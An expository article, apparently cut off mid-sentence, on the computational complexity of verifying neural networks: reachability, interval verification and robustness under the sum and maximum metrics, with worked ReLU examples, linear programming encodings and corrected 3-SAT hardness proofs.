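# When neural network verification is in P or NP: piecewise-linear activations and the sum and maximum metrics

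## Networks, specifications, distances and complexity classes

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, such as all images that differ a little from one photograph of a stop sign. Testing can only sample such a set, while verification must produce either a proof that covers all of it or an input on which the network fails. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the amount of computation they need, describes how hard this is in the worst case. The difficulty depends largely on the function that each node of the network applies and the distance used to measure how much inputs differ. When the function consists of straight pieces and the distance is the sum or the maximum of the coordinate differences, the question can be stated with linear inequalities, and the standard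 problems fall into the classes P, NP and co-NP. Linear inequalities are not enough for curved functions or ordinary Euclidean distance.

### Networks and activations

A feedforward neural network is a graph of nodes in layers, with connections that run only from one layer to the next. The input layer holds n real numbers. Every later node takes the outputs y1, …, yk of the layer before it, forms a weighted sum, and applies an activation function σ:

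y = σ(c1·y1 + … + ck·yk + b)

The constants c1, …, ck are the node's weights and b is its bias. The m nodes of the last layer give the output, so the network N computes a function from ℝ^n to ℝ^m. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) both require rational weights and biases so that each problem instance can be written in finitely many symbols. The network's inputs still range over all real numbers. Wurm defines the size of a network as its number of nodes times the bit length of its longest weight or bias. "Polynomial time" then means polynomial in this size plus the length of the rest of the problem instance.

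An activation function σ is piecewise linear if finitely many breakpoints divide the number line into intervals and σ(z) = az + b on each interval, with rational a, b and breakpoints. The usual example is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has one breakpoint at 0. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope to the left of 0, is also piecewise linear, and so are step functions, since the definition permits jumps. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is not piecewise linear because it is curved.

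The simplest activation function is the identity, σ(z) = z. A network made only of identity nodes is called an identity network, and with any number of layers it computes an affine map x ↦ Ax + b. In a ReLU network, two ReLU nodes can replace any identity node, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

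s1 = 3 + h2, s2 = 2·h1

The outputs s1 and s2 are scores for two classes, and the network assigns an input to the class with the higher score. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) both assign ties to the class with the smallest index. In Wurm's 2026 definition, the output nodes also apply an activation, so a ReLU network never has a negative output. Applying ReLU to s1 and s2 would not change them, because they are never negative.

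| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | s1 | s2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 3/2) | 3/2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 (tie) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The reference point (0, 0) is in class 1. The diagonal lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 pass through it, and a different hidden node switches between its two pieces on each line. The lines divide the plane into four wedges. In the right-hand wedge, both hidden nodes are positive, so s1 = 3 + x1 − x2 and s2 = 2x1 + 2x2. In the upper wedge, only h1 is positive, so s1 = 3 and s2 = 2x1 + 2x2. In the left-hand wedge, both nodes are 0, so s1 = 3 and s2 = 0. In the lower wedge, only h2 is positive, so s1 = 3 + x1 − x2 and s2 = 0. Class 2 has the higher score where x1 + x2 > 3/2 in the upper wedge and where x1 + 3x2 > 3 in the right-hand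 wedge. The border between the classes is therefore a bent line with its kink at (3/4, 3/4).

Each wedge corresponds to one activation pattern, which lists the linear piece that each node's input falls on. Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is an affine map. Two ReLU nodes have four patterns, and k nodes have up to 2^k. Verification is difficult mostly because there can be so many patterns.

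### Specifications and the six decision problems

A specification describes a set of allowed inputs or outputs by a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, all of which must hold. An equation counts as two inequalities. Because the list contains no "or", the set is convex, such as a box, a half-plane or a polytope. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) also allow "or", for example to require that an output lie in [0, 0.25] or in [0.5, 0.75]. They prove that problems with such specifications reduce to reachability, the first problem in the list below.

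Wurm's 2024 paper defines all six problems. In the last three, x̄ is a reference input, and d is a distance on both inputs and outputs.

- Reachability: given a network N, an input specification A and an output specification B, is there an input x in A with N(x) in B?
- Interval verification: given the same data, is N(x) in B for every x in A?
- Network equivalence: do two given networks compute the same function?
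- Classification robustness: given x̄, a radius ε and a class j, does every x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε get class j?
- Standard robustness: given x̄, ε and δ, does every x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε satisfy d(N(x), N(x̄)) ≤ δ?
- Lipschitz robustness: given x̄, ε and L, does every x with d(x, x̄) ≤ ε satisfy d(N(x), N(x̄)) ≤ L·d(x, x̄)?

Wurm defines standard robustness with <, while the list uses ≤. The non-strict inequality fits the paper better because one of its reductions sets δ = 0, and no distance is less than 0. The choice does not affect the complexity, because the algorithms for linear inequalities handle both signs.

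In the example network, suppose the allowed inputs are the square −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and the target outputs are those with s2 ≥ s1 + 1. The answer to the reachability question is yes, because the input (1, 1) gives a target output. Under the maximum metric, the square is the set of points within distance 1 of (0, 0), so the network's classification is not robust at (0, 0) with ε = 1. The smallest δ for which standard robustness holds with ε = 1 is 4, because within the square s1 rises by at most 2, at (1, −1), and s2 by at most 4, at (1, 1). Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 4, since h1 and h2 are each at most |x1| + |x2|, which is at most twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|. In general, Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. The converse fails, because a function can rise steeply close to x̄ and then level off below δ.

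Two networks can be equivalent even when their hidden nodes look quite different. For example, one of Bollig's small networks computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). Swapping x1 and x2 changes the hidden nodes but not the function.

Five of the six problems are about whether a condition holds for all inputs, and only reachability is about whether one holds for some input. Each kind of question can be restated as the negation of the other. For example, interval verification fails exactly when some allowed input violates at least one output inequality. With r output inequalities, it can therefore be decided by solving r reachability problems, one for the violation of each inequality, and it succeeds exactly when the answer to every one is no.

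### Why two distances are linear

The maximum metric, or ℓ∞, is the largest coordinate difference. A ball of radius ε around x̄ in this metric is a box, and 2n inequalities describe it:

−ε ≤ xi − x̄i ≤ ε for i = 1, …, n.

The sum metric, or ℓ1, adds the coordinate differences. Its ball is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. Absolute values are not linear, but |a| is the larger of a and −a, so the condition |x1 − x̄1| + … + |xn − x̄n| ≤ ε says that

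±(x1 − x̄1) ± … ± (xn − x̄n) ≤ ε

holds for every choice of signs. That makes 2^n inequalities, and not one of them is redundant. For any choice of signs, start at x̄ and move every coordinate by slightly more than ε/n in the direction of its sign: the resulting point breaks the inequality with those signs and, if the step is small enough, no other. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784, and 2^784 is about 10^236.

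Auxiliary variables remove the explosion. Add one new variable zi per coordinate and require

xi − x̄i ≤ zi and x̄i − xi ≤ zi for i = 1, …, n, and z1 + … + zn ≤ ε.

These are 2n + 1 inequalities, or 1,569 for the image. If x lies in the ball, then zi = |xi − x̄i| satisfies them all. Conversely, if some z satisfies them, each |xi − x̄i| is at most zi, so these differences sum to at most ε and x lies in the ball. Bollig's notes also use one auxiliary variable per coordinate but set it equal to the absolute difference, which requires a case distinction on the sign. Requiring only an upper bound avoids this.

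The trick works only for stating that a point lies inside the diamond. Stating that it lies outside would require z1 + … + zn > ε, but a point inside can also satisfy this, because the zi may be larger than the true differences. Instead, one can specify a choice of signs whose inequality fails, which takes little information even though there are 2^n candidates. For the box, it is enough to specify one coordinate and which of its two bounds is violated.

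A Euclidean ball cannot be described by finitely many linear inequalities. Any shape they describe has finitely many corners, where a corner is a point that does not lie between two other points of the shape. Every point on the rim of a disc is a corner, since any point between two distinct points of the disc lies strictly inside it. Auxiliary variables do not help, because eliminating them from a system of linear inequalities leaves another shape with finitely many corners. Wurm therefore identifies the sum and maximum metrics as the only p-metrics (sum the p-th powers of the differences, then take the p-th root) that lead to linear constraints.

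With ε = 1, the answer for the example network depends on the metric. The square given by the maximum metric contains (1, 1), which has class 2. In the diamond given by the sum metric, |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, so s2 is at most 2 while s1 is at least 3, and every point keeps class 1.

### Linear programming

Linear programming is the problem of finding a point that satisfies a system of linear inequalities, or one that also maximizes or minimizes a linear function. The decision version is to determine whether a real solution exists. The classical simplex method moves from corner to corner of the solution set. It is fast in practice, but in 1973 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a squashed n-dimensional cube on which it visits all 2^n corners. Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, the ellipsoid method, in 1979.

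The method starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, that inequality rules out half of the ball, so the method encloses the other half in an ellipsoid of smaller volume and tests the new centre. Each step shrinks the volume by a factor that depends only on n. Loosening the inequalities slightly guarantees that the solution set of a solvable system has at least a certain volume, which can be computed from the length of the coefficients. After polynomially many steps, either a centre satisfies every inequality or the ellipsoid is too small to contain the solution set, in which case the system has no solution. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar made prominent in 1984, also run in polynomial time and are much faster in practice.

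Strict inequalities do not make solvability harder to test. If a system includes a·x > b, we can replace that inequality with a·x ≥ b + t, add the constraint t ≤ 1, and maximise t. The original system has a solution exactly when the maximum is positive.

In the example network, classification robustness under the maximum metric can be decided with four linear programs, one for each wedge. For ε = 1, the program for the upper wedge consists of x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the four sides of the square, and 2x1 + 2x2 > 3. The point (1, 1) is a solution, so the network is not robust and the other three programs need not be solved. For ε = 1/2, the same program has no solution because 2x1 + 2x2 is at most 2. The program for the right-hand wedge requires x1 + 3x2 > 3, but x1 + 3x2 is also at most 2, so it has no solution either. In the left-hand and lower wedges, s2 is 0 and cannot exceed s1. The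 network is therefore robust for ε = 1/2, but proving this requires ruling out a solution in all four wedges. With 100 ReLU nodes instead of two, the same procedure could require 2^100 linear programs.

### P, NP, co-NP and ∃ℝ

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Reachability for identity networks is in P because it can be written as a single linear program, with one linear equation for each node and the inequalities from the two specifications. Wurm shows that all six problems are in P for identity networks, whether the robustness problems use the sum or the maximum metric.

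NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof, or certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may take far longer. Reachability for networks with piecewise-linear activations is in NP because an activation pattern serves as the certificate, and an algorithm can check it by solving a linear program.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked efficiently. For networks with piecewise-linear activations, classification robustness under the sum or maximum metric is in co-NP. The four wedges illustrate the difference between "no" and "yes" answers, since one wedge was enough to refute robustness for ε = 1, while proving it for ε = 1/2 required checking all four.

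A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Sälzer and Lange repaired earlier proofs and confirmed that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Completeness for co-NP is defined the same way, and Wurm proves that interval verification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would yield one for every problem in NP and co-NP.

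The class ∃ℝ, "the existential theory of the reals", includes problems that involve multiplying unknowns. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines it as the set of problems that can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether any real numbers satisfy a given formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". The class contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ differs from NP, but most researchers think it probably does.

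Wurm (2023) proves in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with any nonlinear polynomial activation, such as σ(z) = z². Node values in these networks can be too large to serve as short certificates. On input 2, a chain of 30 squaring nodes computes 2 to the power 2^30, which has more than a billion binary digits, so writing down the values inside a small network can take exponential time.

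### Two senses of "tractable"

In the abstract of a 2024 paper, Wurm calls verification problems "conquerable" for piecewise-linear activations and the two linear metrics, with most of them "in P or in NP at most". The problems in P have algorithms that run in polynomial time on every network. For those in NP or co-NP, linear programming can check each case, but the number of cases may grow exponentially. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the problems that are complete for NP or co-NP, and none exists unless P = NP.

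These problems do not necessarily need fully exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, and in October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes a polynomial factor times 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. The algorithm has no practical effect on verifiers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its better version is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

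The phrase "in NP at most" poses a second difficulty because robustness is a question about all inputs. The body of Wurm's 2024 paper correctly places interval verification, equivalence and the three robustness problems in co-NP. Looser usage is widespread. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls robustness verification of ReLU networks NP-complete, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) makes much the same claim even though it defines robustness as a condition on all perturbations.

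Verification is often called NP-complete because verification tools search for a bad input. Isac and colleagues accordingly define a verification query as an existential formula, which is satisfiable when an input with the stated property exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) likewise treats verification as the question of whether some allowed input reaches the accepting set. Under this convention "NP-complete" is correct, and a "yes" answer usually means that the network is unsafe.

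Asking whether a network is robust instead of whether it is unsafe does not affect running time, because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other, but it does matter for proofs. A tool that finds a network unsafe can provide a counterexample that anyone can check quickly, while there may be no comparably short proof that a ReLU network is robust. If short proofs of robustness always existed, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

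## 2017 to 2022: reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete

The theorem that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete first appeared in the appendix of a paper about a verification tool. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method to ReLU nodes and applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They added a short proof of the theorem to explain why such a tool must be slow on some networks. To show membership in NP, they used an input as the certificate, which can be checked by running the network on it and testing both specifications. To show NP-hardness, they translated 3-SAT formulas into networks.

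In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found a gap in Katz and colleagues' membership proof and an error in their hardness proof. They repaired both and saw no reason to doubt the theorem. Their 2022 version also extends the membership result from ReLU to all piecewise-linear activations. The 2021 journal version of Katz and colleagues' paper corrects the hardness proof in a slightly different way but leaves the gap in the membership proof.

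A 2018 hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska has a similar error. It uses the sign function and treats every negative number as "false". Sälzer and Lange point out that negative numbers are not interchangeable in a sum, since 2 + (−3) is negative but 2 + (−1) is positive.

### Membership: the activation pattern as a certificate

A certificate must have polynomial length, but the inputs to a network are real numbers, and the definition of reachability does not limit how many digits they have. For some activations, a short solution may not exist. If a single node computes x² and the target output is 2, the only solutions are √2 and −√2, which are irrational and cannot be written out in full. Using inputs as certificates therefore requires an explanation of why a ReLU network that has a solution always has a short one, which Katz and colleagues did not give.

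Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. For a ReLU network, it consists of one bit per ReLU node: 1 if the node is active (it passes its weighted sum on) and 0 if it is inactive (it outputs 0). A network with 300 ReLU nodes has certificates of 300 bits, however many digits the inputs need. To check a certificate, an algorithm builds a linear program as follows:

1. Take one variable for each input and one variable y for the output of each node. Let s stand for the node's weighted sum plus its bias, which is a linear expression in the variables of the previous layer.
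2. For each identity node, add the equation y = s.
3. For each ReLU node with bit 1, add s ≥ 0 and y = s.
4. For each ReLU node with bit 0, add s ≤ 0 and y = 0.
5. Add the inequalities of the input specification and the output specification.

The program has at most two lines per node besides the specifications, so its size grows linearly with the instance, and an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

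Any solution of this program gives a correct answer, because the constraints for each ReLU node imply y = max(0, s) whichever value its bit has. The variables therefore hold the values that the network computes on those inputs. Conversely, if some allowed input gives a target output, running the network on it shows which ReLU nodes are active, and the values from the run solve the program for that pattern. When s is 0, either bit works, because both give y = 0.

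The overlap does matter for activations with jumps. Suppose a network has a single step node, which outputs 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0. If the allowed inputs are x ≥ 0 and the target output is 0, no allowed input reaches the target. But a program that describes the left piece by x ≤ 0 and y = 0 has the solution x = 0, y = 0, even though the network outputs 1 at x = 0. The program must therefore use the strict inequality x < 0 for the left piece.

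In their 2022 version, Sälzer and Lange do this with a slack variable for each node. The method described earlier for strict inequalities needs only one variable t, which all nodes and both specifications can share. In the example, x < 0 becomes x + t ≤ 0. Together with x ≥ 0, this allows no positive t, so the algorithm correctly rejects the pattern.

With this change, the proof covers every piecewise-linear activation. The certificate names one piece per node, and the program contains that piece's breakpoints and linear formula. Sälzer and Lange add that convolutional networks raise no new difficulty because their layers also consist of piecewise-linear nodes.

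The activation pattern also closes the gap in the original proof. Reachability becomes a linear program only once the pattern is fixed. If a system of linear inequalities is solvable, it has a solution that comes from turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving those. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of this solution is a quotient of two determinants. When the coefficients are rational, the number of digits in these determinants is polynomial in the length of the system. Every reachable target therefore has an input of polynomial length that reaches it, so Katz and colleagues' certificate works.

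For bounded inputs, the same result seems to follow more quickly from mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, because its decision version is also in NP. The standard encoding gives each ReLU node a variable that is either 0 or 1 and selects which of the node's two pieces applies. It also needs a number M that is at least as large as the node's weighted sum can ever become. Sälzer and Lange observe that such a number is guaranteed to exist only if the input specification bounds every input, while reachability also allows unbounded inputs.

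Bollig proves membership in NP for a larger class of questions. Each question is whether there are real numbers that satisfy a formula, which may involve several ReLU networks and combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or". One example is whether two networks give different outputs on some input. The certificate also records which side of each "or" holds.

### Hardness: a 3-SAT formula as a network

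Both Katz and colleagues and Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness by turning a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network and two specifications, so that the target is reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. They build the network from gadgets, small groups of nodes that each compute one simple function. The network has one input xi per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

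The gadget for a negated variable computes 1 − xi, which swaps 0 and 1. A variable without negation enters its clause as xi. If a clause has the literals (variables or negated variables) a, b and c, its gadget computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

When all three literals are 0, the clause gadget outputs 1 − 1 = 0. When at least one is 1, the expression inside the ReLU is 0 or negative, so the gadget outputs 1. The output gadget adds the results for all clauses to get y, and the output specification requires y = m. Without the ReLU in the clause gadget, a clause with two true literals would count twice and could make up for a clause with none.

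This construction is correct only if the inputs are truth values, and the input specification cannot ensure that. The set that it describes is convex, so if it contains 0 and 1 it also contains everything between them. The network itself has to test each input. Sälzer and Lange use the gadget

zi = ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLU nodes together compute |xi − 1/2|, the distance from xi to 1/2. This distance is 1/2 only at 0 and 1, so zi = 0 exactly when xi is a truth value. The output specification requires zi = 0 for every variable, and the input specification can be empty.

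As an example, take the formula

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

With inputs x1, x2 and x3 for p, q and r, the clause gadgets compute

c1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

c2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − (1 − x2) − x3)

and the target is y = c1 + c2 = 2 with z1 = z2 = z3 = 0.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | c1 | c2 | y | z1, z2, z3 | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
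| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1/2, −1/2, −1/2 | no |

At (1, 1, 0), the first clause has two true literals and the second has none. A plain sum of literals would be 2, which matches the target, but the clause gadgets reduce the total to 1. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), every clause gadget outputs 1 even though the input is not a truth assignment, and only the values of z1, z2 and z3 show that it is not.

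The error in the 2017 proof concerns inputs like this one. Katz and colleagues restricted each input to the interval from 0 to 1 and tested it with the gadget

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a very small positive number. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and stated that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But when x lies between ε and 1 − ε, both ReLU nodes are inactive and the result is 0, which is allowed. Every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. In particular, one can set all inputs to 1/2. Each literal is then 1/2, each clause has the sum 3/2, each clause gadget outputs 1, and y is m.

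The target is therefore reachable for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. For example, the eight clauses that contain p, q and r with every combination of negations have no satisfying assignment, since each assignment violates one of them. The faulty network nevertheless reaches y = 8 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Sälzer and Lange's small repair sets ε = 1/2 in the old gadget, shifts its output down by 1/2, and makes the target an exact value. The old gadget would have worked even with a small ε if the specification had required its output to equal ε, because its output equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1.

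The repaired construction takes polynomial time, so reachability is NP-hard. Since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete, and Wurm's 2026 overview of security problems for networks still lists it as such. The construction also connects membership in NP to NP-hardness. For each variable, the activation pattern determines whether xi is below or above 1/2, and the condition zi = 0 then leaves only one possible value, 0 or 1. The activation pattern of the test gadgets therefore encodes a truth assignment, so finding the right pattern is as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

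### Two ReLU nodes for one identity node

The networks built so far mix ReLU nodes with identity nodes. Some identity nodes do arithmetic, such as computing 1 − xi. Others only carry a value through intermediate layers to a later layer that needs it. Practical networks usually use the same activation throughout a hidden layer, so these constructions leave open whether the hardness depends on the mixture.

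Sälzer and Lange remove the identity nodes using the equation s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). Each identity node that passes s to later nodes with weights w1, …, wl becomes two ReLU nodes. One computes ReLU(s) and keeps these weights, and the other computes ReLU(−s) and has the weights −w1, …, −wl. For s = −2, the two nodes output 0 and 2, so a later node receives wi·0 − wi·2 = −2wi, as before. A running example in the *Reluplex* paper has the same form, with one input, two hidden ReLU nodes and one output that always equals the input. The replacement at most doubles the number of nodes in a layer and adds no layers.

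It needs a following layer to do the subtraction, so it does not apply to output nodes. If these must apply ReLU as well, the test gadget has to leave out the final −1/2, and the specification's target becomes zi = 1/2. Otherwise, ReLU would turn the gadget's negative outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 into 0, and the specification would accept those inputs. The output y needs no change, since its target m is positive.

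### How little is enough for hardness

Hardness could still depend on having several layers or many outputs. Sälzer and Lange rule this out with a network that has a single hidden layer and a single output. They merge negations into the clause nodes and combine all conditions into one sum:

y = Σ (ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2)) − Σ ReLU(1 − aj − bj − cj).

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses. The literals of clause j are aj, bj and cj, each either a variable xi or 1 − xi. The hidden layer has 2n + m ReLU nodes. The input specification is 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 for every input, and the target is y = n/2.

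Within these bounds, each variable contributes at most 1/2 to the first sum, and exactly 1/2 only when it is 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts at least 0, and when every variable is 0 or 1, it subtracts 0 only if it has a true literal. So y is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only at a satisfying assignment.

For the formula above, n/2 is 3/2, and the hidden layer has eight nodes. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2 and reaches the target. The input (1, 1, 0) gives 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, because the second clause subtracts 1. The input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives 0. The bounds on the inputs are necessary here, unlike in the network with separate test outputs. Without them, (1/2, 1/2, 2) would also give 3/2, since the third input alone contributes 3/2 and neither clause subtracts anything.

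All the specifications in these reductions are simple, meaning that each inequality contains only one variable, so the hardness does not come from complicated conditions on the inputs or outputs. If the network may contain identity nodes, the problem remains NP-hard even when every ReLU node has only one connection with a non-zero weight. In that construction, ReLU nodes appear only in the gadgets that force each input to be a truth value, 0 or 1. The rest of the construction is linear. Identity nodes compute the sum of the literals in each clause, and the output specification requires each sum to be at least 1. For networks without identity nodes, Sälzer and Lange prove hardness with at most two non-zero connections per node.

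Another possible objection is that the constructions use particular weights and biases, such as −1, 1/2 and 1, which a trained network is unlikely to contain in that combination. Sälzer and Lange answer it by fixing any two positive rational numbers c and d and allowing only −c, 0 and d as weights and biases. Reachability is NP-hard for this class whatever c and d are. The numbers that stand for true and false now depend on c and d. The test gadget computes

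d − c·ReLU(−c·x) − c·ReLU(d·x),

which is 0 only at x = 1/c, which stands for true, and at x = −d/c², which stands for false. With c = 2 and d = 3, the gadget gives 3 at x = 0, falls on both sides, and reaches 0 at x = 1/2 and x = −3/4.

Each variable also has a second input, which supplies the negated literals. An extra output condition forces this second input to be the negative of the first. Chains of identity nodes with weight −c bring the constants to the right size and keep the layers aligned. If c and d are equal, even the value 0 is unnecessary, provided the input specification may contain conditions on more than one variable.

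Separate theorems restrict the network's structure and its weights, and neither shows that reachability is hard for networks that satisfy both restrictions. The network with one hidden layer and one output needs biases such as 1/2 and −1/2 as well as its weights. The network with only three parameter values has eight layers and 2n + 1 outputs.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that any practically relevant class of networks is unlikely to have polynomial-time reachability. Their theorems support this for classes defined by a small number of layers or by the set of permitted weights. The theorems do not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify, because the hard instances encode 3-SAT formulas, and training does not aim to produce such networks. For example, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the 300-node collision-avoidance networks.

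### A tractable case: few ReLU nodes

The membership proof also gives an algorithm that tries every activation pattern instead of guessing one, as with the four wedges of the earlier example network. For k ReLU nodes, this takes at most 2^k linear programs. Katz and colleagues had already described this kind of splitting as the worst case for a general-purpose solver, and reported that the exponential growth also occurs in practice. Sälzer and Lange concluded that reachability is solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU nodes.

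Reachability is in fact fixed-parameter tractable in k, which is stronger than being solvable in polynomial time for each fixed k. It means that the running time is a function of k, here 2^k, times a polynomial whose degree does not depend on k. The difference matters for large networks. A running time of N^k, where N is the size of the instance, is also polynomial for each fixed k, but it amounts to 10^30 steps for N = 1,000 and k = 10. If solving one linear program took N³ steps, the pattern algorithm would need 2^10 · 1,000³, or about 10^12, steps.

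Identity nodes, inputs and outputs do not count towards k. A network with a million inputs and ten ReLU nodes leads to 1,024 linear programs, each large but solvable in polynomial time. An identity network has no ReLU nodes, so it leads to a single program. A single program is also enough when the allowed inputs form a region so small that every ReLU node stays on one piece throughout it. Katz and colleagues mention earlier verification work that considered only such regions and therefore checked only an approximation of the desired property.

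For an activation with p pieces, the number of patterns is at most p^k. The problem is still fixed-parameter tractable if the activation function is fixed in advance. If p can grow with the instance, this bound is not enough to show tractability, because p^k is then a polynomial in p whose degree grows with k.

For the networks that people want to verify, k is usually too large for this method. The collision-avoidance networks are small by current standards, but their 300 ReLU nodes give 2^300 patterns, about 2 · 10^90. Complete verifiers therefore try to rule out most patterns without solving a separate program for each. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange asked whether fixing some other quantity, such as the input dimension, would also make reachability tractable.

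## 2023: how the activation function sets the complexity

In 2023, Wurm extended the study of reachability from ReLU to other activation functions. Reachability is in P for the identity, NP-complete for every piecewise-linear function that is not affine, and ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial. For the exponential function, it is ∃ℝ-hard and may be undecidable. The specifications are linear in all these cases, so the differences in complexity come only from the activation function.

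### Networks as constraint problems

Wurm's proofs translate networks into constraint satisfaction problems. Such a problem has a constraint language, a fixed, finite list of relations between values. An instance consists of unknowns and constraints, and each constraint applies one relation from the language to some of the unknowns. The task is to decide whether the unknowns can be given values that satisfy all the constraints.

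The basic language has three relations on the real numbers: x + y = z, x ≤ y and x = 1. *Essential Convexity and Complexity of Semi-Algebraic Constraints* (Bodirsky, Jonsson and von Oertzen, 2012) shows that this language is as expressive as linear programming. Large coefficients are built by repeated doubling. For example, to form 13x, we add unknowns for 2x, 4x and 8x, then sum 8x, 4x and x. The number of constraints therefore grows with the number of digits in the coefficient rather than with its value.

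An activation function f adds one more relation, y = f(x), to the constraint problem. Wurm proves that the resulting problem and reachability for networks of f-nodes and identity nodes can each be reduced to the other in linear time.

The translation from networks to constraints resembles the linear program for an activation pattern, except that each f-node with weighted sum s and output y gets the constraint y = f(s) instead of a fixed linear piece. The reverse translation makes every unknown an input and puts all the linear constraints into the input specification. For each constraint y = f(x), it adds a hidden f-node with input x and a hidden identity node with input y, and the output specification requires their outputs to be equal.

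The resulting network has only one hidden layer. Extra layers therefore do not make reachability harder when identity nodes are available, because a deep network can be rewritten as constraints, and then as a shallow network with more inputs. Identity nodes are often unnecessary. If f never takes the same value twice and connections may skip layers, Wurm checks y = f(x) with a node that computes f(f(x) − y), which equals f(0) exactly when the constraint holds.

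### Piecewise-linear functions: a gap makes a truth value

Bodirsky and colleagues call a relation essentially convex if the line segment between any two of its points contains only finitely many points outside the relation. The relation x ≠ 0 is essentially convex because 0 is the only point outside it. They prove that adding finitely many relations made of linear pieces with rational coefficients keeps the constraint problem in P if all of them are essentially convex and makes it NP-hard otherwise.

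For an activation function, the relation is its graph, the set of points (x, f(x)). The graph of an affine function is a straight line, so it contains the segment between any two of its points. No other function on the whole number line has an essentially convex graph. Even the graph of a function that is 0 everywhere except for f(0) = 1 is not essentially convex, since the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) meets it only at the endpoints. Reachability is therefore NP-hard for every piecewise-linear activation that is not affine, and it is in NP because the activation pattern serves as a certificate.

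What the hardness proof needs from the function is two rational points on its graph whose connecting segment misses the graph along a whole interval. For ReLU, (−1, 0) and (1, 1) will do. The point a fraction t of the way along the segment is (2t − 1, t), and it lies on the graph when

ReLU(2t − 1) = t.

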